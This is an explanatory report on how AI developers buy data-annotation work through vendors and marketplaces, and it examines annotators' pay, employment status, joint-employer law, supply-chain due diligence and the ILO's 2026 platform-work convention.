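# Overseeing the vendors that recruit and pay data annotators: contracts, labour standards and the limits of a buyer's control

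## How annotation is bought, and who stands between the buyer and the annotator

Data annotation is the human work that goes into the examples AI models learn from and the tests developers run on them. An early landmark was ImageNet, a database of 14 million pictures used in 2012 to show the power of modern image recognition. More than 50,000 people labelled it, according to Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) in *Where does AI come from?* Annotators still label pictures, and for current language models they also compare answers, write better ones, draw up grading criteria, and try to provoke the model into harmful output.

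The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, calls annotation work "data enrichment" in its 2021 white paper, *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services*. An annotator is anyone paid to do this work, whether as an employee or a freelancer. The buyer is the AI developer or research team that pays for it. Between the two there is usually a vendor, a company that sells annotation and recruits and pays the annotators, either directly or through other companies.

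### What annotators do for a current model

The chip maker NVIDIA documented one ranking project in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Each annotator saw a conversation with a chatbot and two possible replies. The annotator flagged the task if it was unusable (for instance, because it contained personal data) and rated each reply on five scales. They then chose a verdict, ranging from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other, and justified it in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each pair independently. The researchers kept the three verdicts that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were too far apart. The final dataset contains 40,476 comparisons.

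Developers use such judgments to train a second model to predict what people will like, and this model then rewards the chatbot for producing it. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, credits it with ChatGPT's humanlike fluency.

Ranking alone has limits, and much of the newer work consists of writing. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 annotators for a 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, *You Could Be Next*, which also ran in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Software can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy, so AI companies pay professionals to write one. An annotator spends hours on a single task, inventing a question that a user might ask, writing the ideal answer (a "golden output") and listing in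 detail what makes it ideal (a "rubric"). Some projects accept only "stumpers", which are requests that the current model fails. In others, lawyers or consultants spend days playing the staff of an invented company and producing its emails, minutes and forecasts, so that another team can set problems for the model within that company.

Developers obtain safety testing through the same channels. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how language models acquire their values, quotes Anthropic as saying that outside data workers chose between Claude 3's answers, evaluated them, and tested the model adversarially for safety weaknesses.

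A buyer could in principle hire its own staff for all this work, but a single project can need many people with very different skills. For one dataset, NVIDIA's project drew on more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, including science graduates, working programmers and fluent speakers of 13 languages. According to the Partnership on AI, an in-house team can give the best quality and security, but it is expensive and hard to enlarge.

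### Five routes to an annotator

The routes differ in who recruits annotators, who sets their pay, who gives them instructions and who can speak to them. Projects often combine routes.

| Route | Who recruits | Who sets pay | Who gives instructions | Who can speak to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting tasks on a crowdwork platform | The platform gathers the pool; the buyer may filter it | The buyer, usually per task | The buyer, in writing | The buyer, to a limited degree |
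| Managed vendor | The vendor or its subcontractors | The vendor | The buyer drafts; the vendor refines and passes them on | The vendor's managers |
| Outsourcing firm | The firm | The firm | The firm's supervisors, from the buyer's guidelines | Supervisors daily; the buyer sometimes |
| Marketplace for experts | The marketplace, sometimes through another recruiter | The marketplace | The marketplace's project managers | Project managers, mostly by chat |
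| In-house team or direct hire | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer |

A crowdwork platform offers tasks online to a large pool of people. Most of them work as independent contractors, so in most countries they have no right to a minimum wage or paid leave. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, became the model for later platforms. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) rates the crowd as the cheapest option and the quickest to start, suited to simple tasks, but notes that the buyer has little means of supervising or talking to individual annotators. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that project managers usually know individually hired freelancers by name, while crowdworkers stay more or less anonymous.

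A managed vendor finds, trains and supervises the annotators for the buyer. It may use its own staff, bring in subcontractors or post the tasks on a crowdwork platform, and the Partnership on AI found that buyers cannot always tell which. The buyer's contact is with the vendor. For Meta's image model *SAM 3* (2025), the researchers met the vendor every week and answered its questions in a spreadsheet and a chat, while the vendor set the hourly wage.

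An outsourcing firm staffs projects with its own employees or contract staff, often in an office. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) distinguish outsourcing firms, where people manage the work, from crowdwork platforms, where algorithms do. In Madagascar, where such firms grew out of the call-centre trade, Tubaro and colleagues met annotators who had company computers and employment contracts, though the contracts were often short. These annotators had daily contact with colleagues and managers, and occasionally with the client.

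Marketplaces for experts are the newest way to buy annotation. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as labour middlemen who supply coders, lawyers and bankers to AI developers at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a writer he calls Katya, answered an advertisement from a company named Crossing Hurdles that led her to a Mercor page, where an AI system interviewed her. She signed a contract, agreed to monitoring software on her computer, and joined a chat channel with several hundred others. Mercor's managers paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it, and a later, harder project paid $8 an hour less.

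Other teams do without a vendor. For *MedFabric* (2026), a dataset of invented medical claims, the researchers recruited three annotators with biomedical training by cold email, paid each $50 an hour and explained the work to each on a call. This is workable with only three annotators. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic's researchers also recruited annotators themselves in 2022, on Mechanical Turk and later on the freelance site Upwork. By 2024, when it released Claude 3, the company was describing several outside platforms as "responsible for engaging and managing data workers".

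### From the research team to the annotator

The first gap between buyer and annotator is within the buyer's own organisation. According to the Partnership on AI, different people, from data scientists to executives, define the work, choose the vendor and deal with it. In a large company, the contract will often be held by a procurement department, which negotiates and signs purchases. A researcher can then write the guidelines and inspect the labels without seeing the price, the deadline or the subcontracting terms, while the procurement officer may never see an annotation task.

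A small team that does both jobs knows more, but it still doesn't know what annotators earn. For *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of companies' statements on modern slavery, the research team approached several vendors itself and shortlisted two. It estimated from the payment structure that the vendor received at least $18 per hour of annotation. The team believed this was enough for annotators to receive a fair wage after the vendor's costs, but that was a second estimate based on the first.

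NVIDIA bought its general, science and coding comparisons from Scale AI and its multilingual ones from Translated. Scale AI's annotators mostly found one reply clearly better, while the ratings from Translated's annotators clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues had to guess at the reason. Scale AI might have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more firmly, or the multilingual questions might simply have been easier. So a buyer can lose sight of something that affects the data itself, apart from any question of working conditions. NVIDIA also obtained consent to use the data through the vendors. According to the paper, Scale AI takes skill, project and local living costs into account when setting pay, and Translated's active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage.

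The vendor may then pass the work on. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a field study at two annotation companies, found that some firms hand parts of a large project to other firms when they lack the staff, and that large clients sometimes split one dataset among several companies. People in the trade worry about vendors subcontracting without the buyer's permission. Subsidiaries can also make the supply chain harder to trace. Scale AI ran its crowdwork platform under a different name, Remotasks, citing client confidentiality, according to a 2023 investigation excerpted by Gruber (2023). The investigation described the supply chain as "deliberately hard to map" and attributed this to buyers, who insist on secrecy because annotation tasks reveal what they are building.

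Several companies can stand between the buyer and the annotator. Tubaro and colleagues traced the chain above one worker in France who checked whether an American technology company's voice assistant had interpreted its users correctly. The company used a Chinese platform, which had advertised the job on a Japanese website and left the recruitment to a Spanish subcontractor, while a contractor in Italy managed the daily work. In Madagascar, the same researchers found chains that extended beyond the last registered account. People with a good reputation on an international platform took on tasks and shared them among relatives and friends, whom nobody formally employed.

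A buyer that owns the annotation platform can still have little direct contact with the annotators. Microsoft runs its own crowdwork platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, but annotators enter it through vendors such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which handle registration, payment and support. In *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), an Egyptian annotator says that pay goes from Microsoft's system to Clickworker, which holds it for 39 days, then to PayPal, and at the start of the next month to a bank card. An annotator with a missing payment could ask any of these companies, but Microsoft is the least likely to answer.

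Buyers and annotators often don't know who the other is. Mercor's managers referred to the company whose model Katya was training only as "the client". Dzieza's other interviewees worked under project code names and guessed at the rest, including whether hundreds or thousands of people shared the project. Annotators who do find out who the client is are not allowed to tell anyone, even their colleagues. An annotator who doesn't know the buyer's identity has no obvious way to complain to the buyer, or to learn that it has published a standard for how vendors should treat people. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that several industry teams have tried out better communication between engineers and annotation teams, along with new pay structures.

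### How many vendors, and how many annotators

Buyers rarely name their vendors, so outsiders have to identify them from public sources. The widest recent attempt is Silva's 2026 report for SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, titled *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Silva searched media reports, union statements and company publications and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for this work. Amazon had 18, and Google and Microsoft had 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though their annotators may live elsewhere. The true number of intermediaries may be higher, because the count relies on public information and Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. The business database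 Crunchbase lists almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling.

Silva sorts the 30 by type, with Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama among the outsourcing firms and Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI among the crowdwork platforms. These types overlap. Tubaro and colleagues describe both Appen and Clickworker as self-service marketplaces that have moved towards hiring, training and supervising teams, and NVIDIA bought a managed service from Scale AI. A buyer will learn more from asking how a vendor plans to staff the project than from knowing the vendor's type.

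Most figures for the size of the workforce come from the vendors' own publicity. Amazon advertises more than 500,000 independent contractors through Mechanical Turk, and sells access to them and to other vendors within its cloud service. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. Mercor reports about 30,000 professionals working each week, whereas the larger figures appear to include everyone available. Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 large firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients.

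The trade is growing even though models can now do some annotation themselves. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a report by The Information that 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, from late November, reported that the company was planning an Asian office and looking for clients among Chinese developers.

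### Why the work sits outside the buyer

One explanation for why buyers outsource annotation is that they need flexibility and skills they cannot keep on the payroll. The other is that outsourcing is cheaper and distances them from responsibility for the workers. Tubaro and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on both, from questionnaires with 908 annotators in France, 294 in Madagascar and 2,428 in Spain and Latin America, plus several hundred interviews.

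Their findings suggest that buyers choose a kind of vendor largely on flexibility and trust. Simple, high-volume jobs, such as recording voices or tagging objects, went mainly to open platforms, where a buyer can add hundreds of people quickly and owes them nothing afterwards. Confidential or intricate work went to firms with offices and longer relationships. In one case, workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo watched for shoplifters through French shop cameras that were supposed to detect theft automatically, a job no client would post to an anonymous crowd.

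Cost and distance better explain why buyers outsource annotation. A company that buys annotation no longer has to manage annotators or set their wages, yet it still dictates the standard of the work. An employment contract alone does not make annotators secure. Malagasy annotators had contracts and were better off than the Venezuelans, many of them highly educated, who took the worst-paid tasks on international platforms, but the Malagasy annotators still faced late payment and wages that lagged behind inflation. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that conditions are bleak even at conventional firms in the chain. Google and Meta have pointed to their vendors when workers sued them, although the law can sometimes treat a buyer as a joint employer, responsible alongside the vendor.

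This evidence shows more about the effects of outsourcing than about buyers' motives. Tubaro and colleagues note that case studies are poorly suited to testing causes, and the two motives are hard to separate in practice. In NVIDIA's project, 59% of the science annotators were in the United States. Of the coding annotators, who all needed experience as software engineers, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. A buyer could end up with those figures whether it was looking for programmers or for cheaper programmers.

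## What the law requires of the vendor and of the buyer

Three legal questions determine what an annotator can claim and from whom. The first is whether the annotator is an employee of the vendor or an independent contractor. The second is whether the law treats the buyer as a joint employer, so that it shares liability for wages with the vendor or must bargain with a union. The third is whether the buyer has a duty of due diligence, which would require it to look for harm in its supply chain and act on it even if it employs none of the annotators. The answers are independent. For example, a buyer may owe due diligence towards freelancers whom nobody employs, and a court can rule that it is a joint employer of the vendor's employees.

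### Employee or independent contractor

According to Clarkson, a law firm that represents annotators in California, state law entitles employees to a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, prompt payment, reimbursement of expenses and accurate payroll records. Independent contractors are not entitled to any of these.

Under California's main test, a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves that it does not control how the person works, that the work falls outside the company's usual business, and that the person runs an independent trade in the same kind of work. An annotation vendor will struggle to prove the second point because it sells annotation. Federal wage law is less strict, and treats workers as employees if they depend economically on the company rather than really being in business for themselves.

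Clarkson sued Scale AI and its subsidiaries, including Outlier and Remotasks, in San Francisco in December 2024, and Surge AI in the same court in May 2025. Both suits allege deliberate misclassification. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle *McKinney v. Scale AI*, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, another employment law firm. The firm calls the case a test of whether California protects AI data workers as it protects other supervised workers, but no court decided that question because the case settled. The Surge complaint is against Surge, though it names Meta and OpenAI as clients whose projects the annotators worked on, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Neither suit is known to have produced a judgment on whether annotators are employees.

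These cases can affect buyers even when nobody sues them. A vendor that treats its annotators as contractors can quote a price that leaves out overtime and payroll taxes. If a court reclassifies the annotators as employees, the vendor must raise its price or absorb the cost, possibly halfway through a project.

The European Union has gone further. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that people who work through a platform are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that one in five platform workers has the wrong employment status. Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. They must declare work in the country where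 people perform it, even across borders (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

The directive covers online work as well as delivery and driving. It applies to work done inside the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. It therefore covers annotators in Spain whom an American marketplace manages by algorithm, but not the same marketplace's annotators in Madagascar.

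Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing a day before the deadline, found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026), unions warn that some governments may use the occasion to cut existing protection.

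The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until it is part of national law. An annotator in Germany cannot yet hold a vendor to the new presumption. The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that are late, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over an overdue whistle-blower law, but a fine does not help the annotator. Other European rules, including data protection law, apply whatever a worker's status. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) covers complaints made under that law in October 2026.

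### When the buyer counts as an employer too

American courts and agencies use several tests for joint employment. In wage cases, many courts start from four factors that a federal appeals court set out in *Bonnette* (1983): who could hire and fire, who supervised schedules or working conditions, who set the rate and method of pay, and who kept the employment records. No single factor is decisive. A buyer found to be a joint employer can owe wages that the vendor fails to pay.

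For union matters, the National Labor Relations Board applies a stricter rule, written in 2020. A company is a joint employer only if it exercises "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one essential term of employment: wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision or direction. A contractual right that the company never uses is supporting evidence at most. The board adopted a broader rule in 2023, under which unused or indirect control could have been enough, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2024.

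In 2023 the board applied the 2020 rule to a team in Austin that worked on YouTube Music content and was employed by Cognizant, an outsourcing firm. It found that Google was the team's joint employer, based on Google's control over supervision, benefits and hours. The team voted 41 to 0 for a union. Google said that it had no objection to a union but did not control the workers' terms of employment, and it refused to bargain so that it could contest the finding in court. The team lost its work when Cognizant's contract with Google ended in early 2024. A federal appeals court later set the dispute aside as moot, so no court decided whether the board was right. The finding did not save the workers' jobs, because a buyer can end a contract before it has to bargain.

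Google gave the same reply about the raters who judge answers for its AI products. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a Google vendor, had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated Gemini and Google's AI search summaries, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two of them complained to the labour board. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions. It added that it audits suppliers against its code of conduct. Google evidently believes it can audit a vendor's treatment of workers without becoming their employer.

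Kenyan courts have gone further against a buyer than American ones, though so far only in interim rulings. Daniel Motaung, who reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi as an employee of the outsourcing firm Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022 over pay, psychological harm and union suppression. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company with no business in the country. In February 2023 the employment court refused to remove Meta from the case.

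A month later more than 180 moderators brought a second suit. Sama was closing its moderation work, and they alleged that the replacement contractor, Majorel, had been told not to hire them. In June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya found provisionally that Meta was their principal employer and Sama its agent, because Meta supplied the work and the digital workspace and set the accuracy standards. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals and allowed both suits to go to trial. The rulings allowed the moderators to sue Meta in Kenya but did not finally decide who employed them.

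The plaintiffs were content moderators, but their working arrangements resemble those of annotators. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a woman she calls Grace, who helped train Meta's AI systems as an employee of Sama. Grace recorded her attendance in Sama's software, while Meta's system logged her output and bathroom breaks. Every tool she used for the work was Meta's. On 16 April 2026, after Meta gave notice that it was ending the work, Sama announced that it was making Grace and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant. Meta said that Sama was the employer, and Sama said that it had complied with Kenyan law.

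A judge who reasoned as Ongaya did would give those tools and logs great weight. An American court applying the four wage factors might hesitate to treat Meta as an employer, because Sama paid Grace and Meta did not choose whom to dismiss. The details of Meta's tracking come from workers' accounts, and neither company answered Arends's questions.

### Due diligence by a buyer that employs nobody

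The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies of every size, whether or not they employ the workers affected. They distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it through a supplier. A buyer that sets a deadline its vendor can meet only with unpaid overtime arguably contributes to the harm and should help to put it right. If a vendor withholds wages for reasons of its own, the buyer is linked to the harm and should use its influence over the vendor. Companies should also carry out due diligence, which means finding such risks, acting on them, checking whether the action worked and telling the public what they did. The principles are not law, and nobody can sue under them.

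The EU turned much of this into law in its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, then narrowed it before any company had to comply. The original version covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Amendments adopted in February 2026 raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. They also removed the common EU rule on compensation for victims and capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover. Member states have until July 2028 to pass national laws, and companies must comply from July 2029.

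Several countries have laws of their own:

| Law | Buyers it covers | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive, as amended in 2026 | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover; other companies with over €1.5 billion in EU turnover | Find, prevent and end harm in the supply chain, from July 2029 |
| French duty of vigilance law, 2017 | French companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, subsidiaries included | Publish and carry out a plan that includes regular suppliers; victims can seek damages |
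| German Supply Chain Act, in force since 2023 | Companies with 1,000 employees in Germany | Assess direct suppliers every year; look further down the chain on concrete signs of abuse |
| Norwegian Transparency Act, 2022 | Larger and medium-sized companies | Carry out due diligence, publish an account of it and answer questions from the public |
| UK Modern Slavery Act, 2015 | Companies doing business in the UK with £36 million in turnover | Publish a yearly statement, which may say that the company took no steps |

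These thresholds exempt most research groups and start-ups. The EU directive can still cover a large American developer with a small staff, because its threshold for non-EU companies depends only on their turnover within the EU.

The German law suits annotation poorly because it requires routine checks on direct suppliers, while the worst conditions may be at a subcontractor or on a crowdwork platform that the vendor uses. A buyer must investigate those only once it has concrete information about a violation, so a buyer that doesn't know its supply chain has to do less. In 2025 the German government also moved to drop companies' reporting duty and limit fines to serious breaches. Norway's law is more useful to outsiders, because a journalist, a union or an annotator who knows the buyer's name can ask how it deals with a particular risk, and the company generally has three weeks to answer.

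### The new treaty on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour treaties. On 12 June 2026 it adopted its first treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The treaty, *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (ILO, 2026), protects both employees and self-employed workers, whether they work online or in person. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists data labelling among the kinds of work the treaty covers. *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* (Dragstra, 2026) quotes Amanda Brown, who negotiated for the workers' side, speaking of those "who label the data that trains our machines".

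The treaty defines a "digital labour platform" as a person or company that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request, and not every vendor meets this definition. A crowdwork platform that assigns tasks by algorithm clearly does, but an outsourcing firm whose supervisors hand out the work in an office may not. Sites that only carry job advertisements are excluded, according to *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026). A state may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if it consults both sides and gives its reasons.

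The treaty requires governments to ensure that workers' employment status is classified correctly, "guided mainly by the facts" of how they work and are paid. Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026), written by employment lawyers for corporate readers, points out that the treaty contains no presumption of employment. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, says in effect that it leaves each country free to create one. The two readings are compatible, and under both, national law decides whether workers are presumed to be employees.

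The pay rules depend on that choice. All platform workers must receive what they are due in full and on time, with clear information about deductions. Employees must earn at least the minimum wage, and expenses they bear do not count towards it. For the self-employed, a state need only "give consideration" to a similar minimum. A self-employed annotator whose contract promises $2 an hour would therefore be entitled to receive it on time, with any deductions explained, but the treaty would not raise the rate.

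It is stronger on management by software. Before people start work, a platform must tell them which automated systems will monitor or evaluate them, and how these systems affect their working conditions and access to tasks. A worker can ask for a written explanation of an automated decision that does significant harm. If the system withholds pay, suspends an account or ends the engagement, the worker can also ask for a review "as appropriate". The platform must ensure "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano takes this to mean a person with the power to reverse the decision, but governments could require less. The ILO ran out of time to finish a companion document with more detailed guidance.

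The treaty also covers the chains of companies common in annotation. It defines an "intermediary" as a company that supplies a worker to a platform, either under contracts with both or as part of a subcontracting chain. A state that permits intermediaries must decide which duties fall on them and which on the platform. Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working life, concludes that platforms cannot escape the treaty by working through third parties.

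Clients have no comparable duties. The text mentions them as parties who may be in another country and as people who might harass a worker. The closest it comes to giving them an obligation is in an article on health and safety, under which states are to set out the responsibilities of platforms, workers and "other relevant actors". A government could include clients among those actors but does not have to. A buyer that runs its own annotation platform, however, might have a platform's duties. Microsoft's crowdwork system, which annotators enter through vendors such as Clickworker, looks much like a platform supplied by intermediaries, and if it counts as one, Microsoft would have those duties.

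The treaty takes effect a year after a second state ratifies it. No ratification had been reported by early December 2026, so it is unlikely to bind any state before December 2027. Unions in Mauritius met their labour minister in September to press for ratification (BWI, *Mauritius*). The United States and New Zealand voted against the treaty, and 11 governments abstained, including Germany, the United Kingdom and India (RIPESS, 2026). The law firm Littler considers ratification unlikely in the United States and more likely in many European countries (*ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*).

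Kenya or the Philippines could ratify the treaty and regulate an American vendor's work there despite American opposition, because a state that ratifies must apply the treaty to platforms operating and people working in its territory. The treaty also gives preference to the law of the country where the work takes place, although it allows for exceptions and for what the contract provides. De Stefano argues that a vendor should not be able to get around this preference with a contract term that makes annotators bring disputes in a distant court.

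### Whether oversight makes the buyer liable

Lawyers who advise buyers often warn against too much oversight. Control over pay, hiring or discipline is evidence of joint employment, so a buyer that looks after its vendor's annotators may owe them wages or have to bargain with their union. In 2019 Google began requiring American suppliers to pay staff who worked on its projects at least $15 an hour and to provide health insurance. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Google had dropped the requirement, a change that would help it avoid bargaining with suppliers' unions.

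The labour board's 2020 rule is unusually specific about what counts as direct control, which makes it possible to test the warning act by act:

| What the buyer does | Direct control under the 2020 rule? |
|---|---|
| Sets the actual wage the vendor pays its staff | Yes |
| Pays the vendor's costs plus a margin, even with a cap on the wages it will reimburse | No |
| Decides which people the vendor hires or dismisses | Yes |
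| Reports poor work, or refuses to keep someone on its project | No, if the vendor decides what happens to the person's job |
| Instructs the vendor's staff in how to do the work, or appraises them | Yes |
| Gives limited, routine instructions on what to do, where and when | No |
| Assigns individual schedules and tasks | Yes |
| Describes the work it wants and sets a deadline for the project | No |

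Even an act marked "yes" must be substantial, so an isolated instance will not usually make a buyer a joint employer. The rule does not list auditing as a form of control. A buyer that inspects payslips, interviews annotators or asks a vendor to correct an underpayment is checking the vendor's decisions.

Courts have treated inspection in much the same way. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers at the company's foreign suppliers relied on a code of conduct that required suppliers to obey labour law and let Walmart inspect their factories. A federal appeals court held that Walmart was not their employer, because its terms on deadlines, quality and price were ordinary purchasing terms and did not give it day-to-day control of the workers. A Canadian court dismissed a claim against the retailer Loblaws over the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, although Loblaws had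 adopted supplier standards and commissioned audits.

In *Doe v. Wal-Mart*, Walmart owed the workers no duty to inspect partly because it had reserved the right to inspect but had not promised to use it. A buyer worried about liability might therefore publish a standard, keep the right to inspect and rarely use it. That approach is riskier under English law. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), a case about a mining company and its Zambian subsidiary, the UK Supreme Court said that a parent company may owe a duty to people its subsidiary harms if it publicly claims to supervise the subsidiary and then fails to do so. The case did not involve a buyer and a vendor, but its reasoning suggests a risk for any company that advertises oversight it does not carry out.

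A minimum rate of pay is the hardest case. A buyer that requires the vendor to pay annotators exactly $18 an hour has set their wage. A floor of $18 lets the vendor pay more, but the buyer has still, in practice, set the wage of any annotator the vendor would otherwise have paid $12. The YouTube Music finding relied partly on Google's control over benefits, so lawyers have some reason to worry about pay floors. A buyer can reduce the risk by paying the vendor enough to meet the floor and letting it set each person's rate, though neither step eliminates the risk.

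Advocates of buyer responsibility reply that buyers already control the work when data quality is at stake. Annotation guidelines explain how to judge an answer, and some buyers also score each annotator's accuracy or require their own software. These practices are closer to supervision than reading a payslip is. In Kenya, Meta's workspace and performance standards, rather than any welfare policy, persuaded Justice Ongaya. A buyer that won't ask about pay for fear of looking like an employer takes a greater risk of that by monitoring output minute by minute.

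They also dispute that buyers should try to avoid responsibility at all. Silva, who wrote SOMO's report on the intermediaries, told Arends that big technology companies create both the demand for the work and the conditions in which people do it, and could use that power to improve those conditions. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for the German development ministry based on consultations in Africa and Asia, found that subcontracting designed to shift risk leaves many data workers outside the protection of national labour law. On this view, joint employment law is meant to make buyers liable when they control pay and dismissal.

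According to the official commentary on the UN Guiding Principles, due diligence should help a company facing a legal claim show that it took every reasonable step, but does not automatically clear it of liability. The risk of liability is therefore a good reason for a buyer to leave hiring, individual pay and discipline to the vendor, but not to avoid asking what the vendor decided. Due diligence law may soon require a large buyer to show that it did ask.

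## Choosing a vendor and testing its answers

A buyer has the most influence before it signs a contract, while the vendor wants the work and the buyer can still go elsewhere. According to the Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance*, buyers and vendors often focus on cost and timeline and unintentionally overlook the treatment of annotators. The guidance lists questions for buyers who want to raise the subject.

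### Five guidelines and a list of questions

The questions build on five guidelines for teams that commission annotation, which the organisation published in 2022 and set out again in the Partnership on AI's *Feedback on PAI’s Guidelines and Resources*:

1. Pay every annotator more than the local living wage, meaning pay that covers a decent basic standard of living in that place. It is often higher than the legal minimum wage.
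2. Design a pilot and run it before the full project, so that a small group of annotators can point out unclear instructions and other problems.
3. Choose annotators whose experience suits the task.
4. Give them verified instructions or training materials.
5. Set up clear and regular ways to communicate with them.

The guidelines depend on one another. To check whether a price per task amounts to a living wage, someone has to know how long the task takes, and a pilot is the first chance to find out. Annotators who misread the instructions may have to redo their work unpaid, so bad instructions can also lower their hourly pay.

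The Partnership on AI developed the guidelines and supporting resources with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which then put them into practice. *PAI and DeepMind Collaborate to Develop Tools for Sourcing Enriched Data Responsibly* describes the aim as turning general recommendations into guidance that a working laboratory could act on. DeepMind's adoption suggests that this is feasible, at least for a large company that helped to write the resources. It is weak evidence that annotators were better off, because the announcement lists their experience among the feedback that the organisation still planned to gather.

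A laboratory's rules also achieve little if its vendors don't follow them. According to *Protecting AI’s Essential Workers*, the Partnership on AI concluded after a 2023 workshop with AI developers that developers would have to work closely with vendors to improve conditions. It issued the vendor guidance for comment in August 2024.

The guidance divides a project into four phases. First, the buyer and the vendor vet each other. During contract negotiation, they agree on who will handle complaints, who will survey annotators, and who will pay for welfare measures. While the project runs, they discuss annotators' questions and productivity targets every week, and hours, pay and satisfaction every month or quarter. After the project ends, they review what to change next time.

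The Partnership on AI does not seem to have finished the document. In July 2026, its page *Responsible Sourcing Across the Data Supply Line* mentioned no final version. A buyer can still use the questions but cannot present them to a vendor as an agreed industry standard.

### Telling evidence from assurance

The draft has no model answers. The Partnership on AI explained in the draft's feedback form, *Public Comment*, that vendors work in too many different ways for model answers to suit them all, and that it was wary of "setting an arbitrary ceiling". A buyer therefore has to decide for itself what counts as a good answer. Problems that outside researchers have found at vendors are a useful guide.

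| Question | A mere assurance | Evidence that would support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do you set pay and test it? | A statement that pay exceeds the living wage | The living-wage figure for each place and its source; records of a timed trial by annotators; payslips from a similar project |
| How do you recruit? | A description of a large, vetted network | The name of every recruiter and subcontractor; the job advertisement; the contract annotators sign |
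| How precisely do you know where annotators are? | A list of countries | Headcounts by city or district, and how the vendor established them |
| Do you ever withhold or delay wages? | A promise to pay on time and in full | Every ground for non-payment, in writing; due dates and actual payment dates; what annotators say they received |
| How many people leave? | A single low percentage | A year of starts and departures by reason, including contracts that the vendor did not renew |

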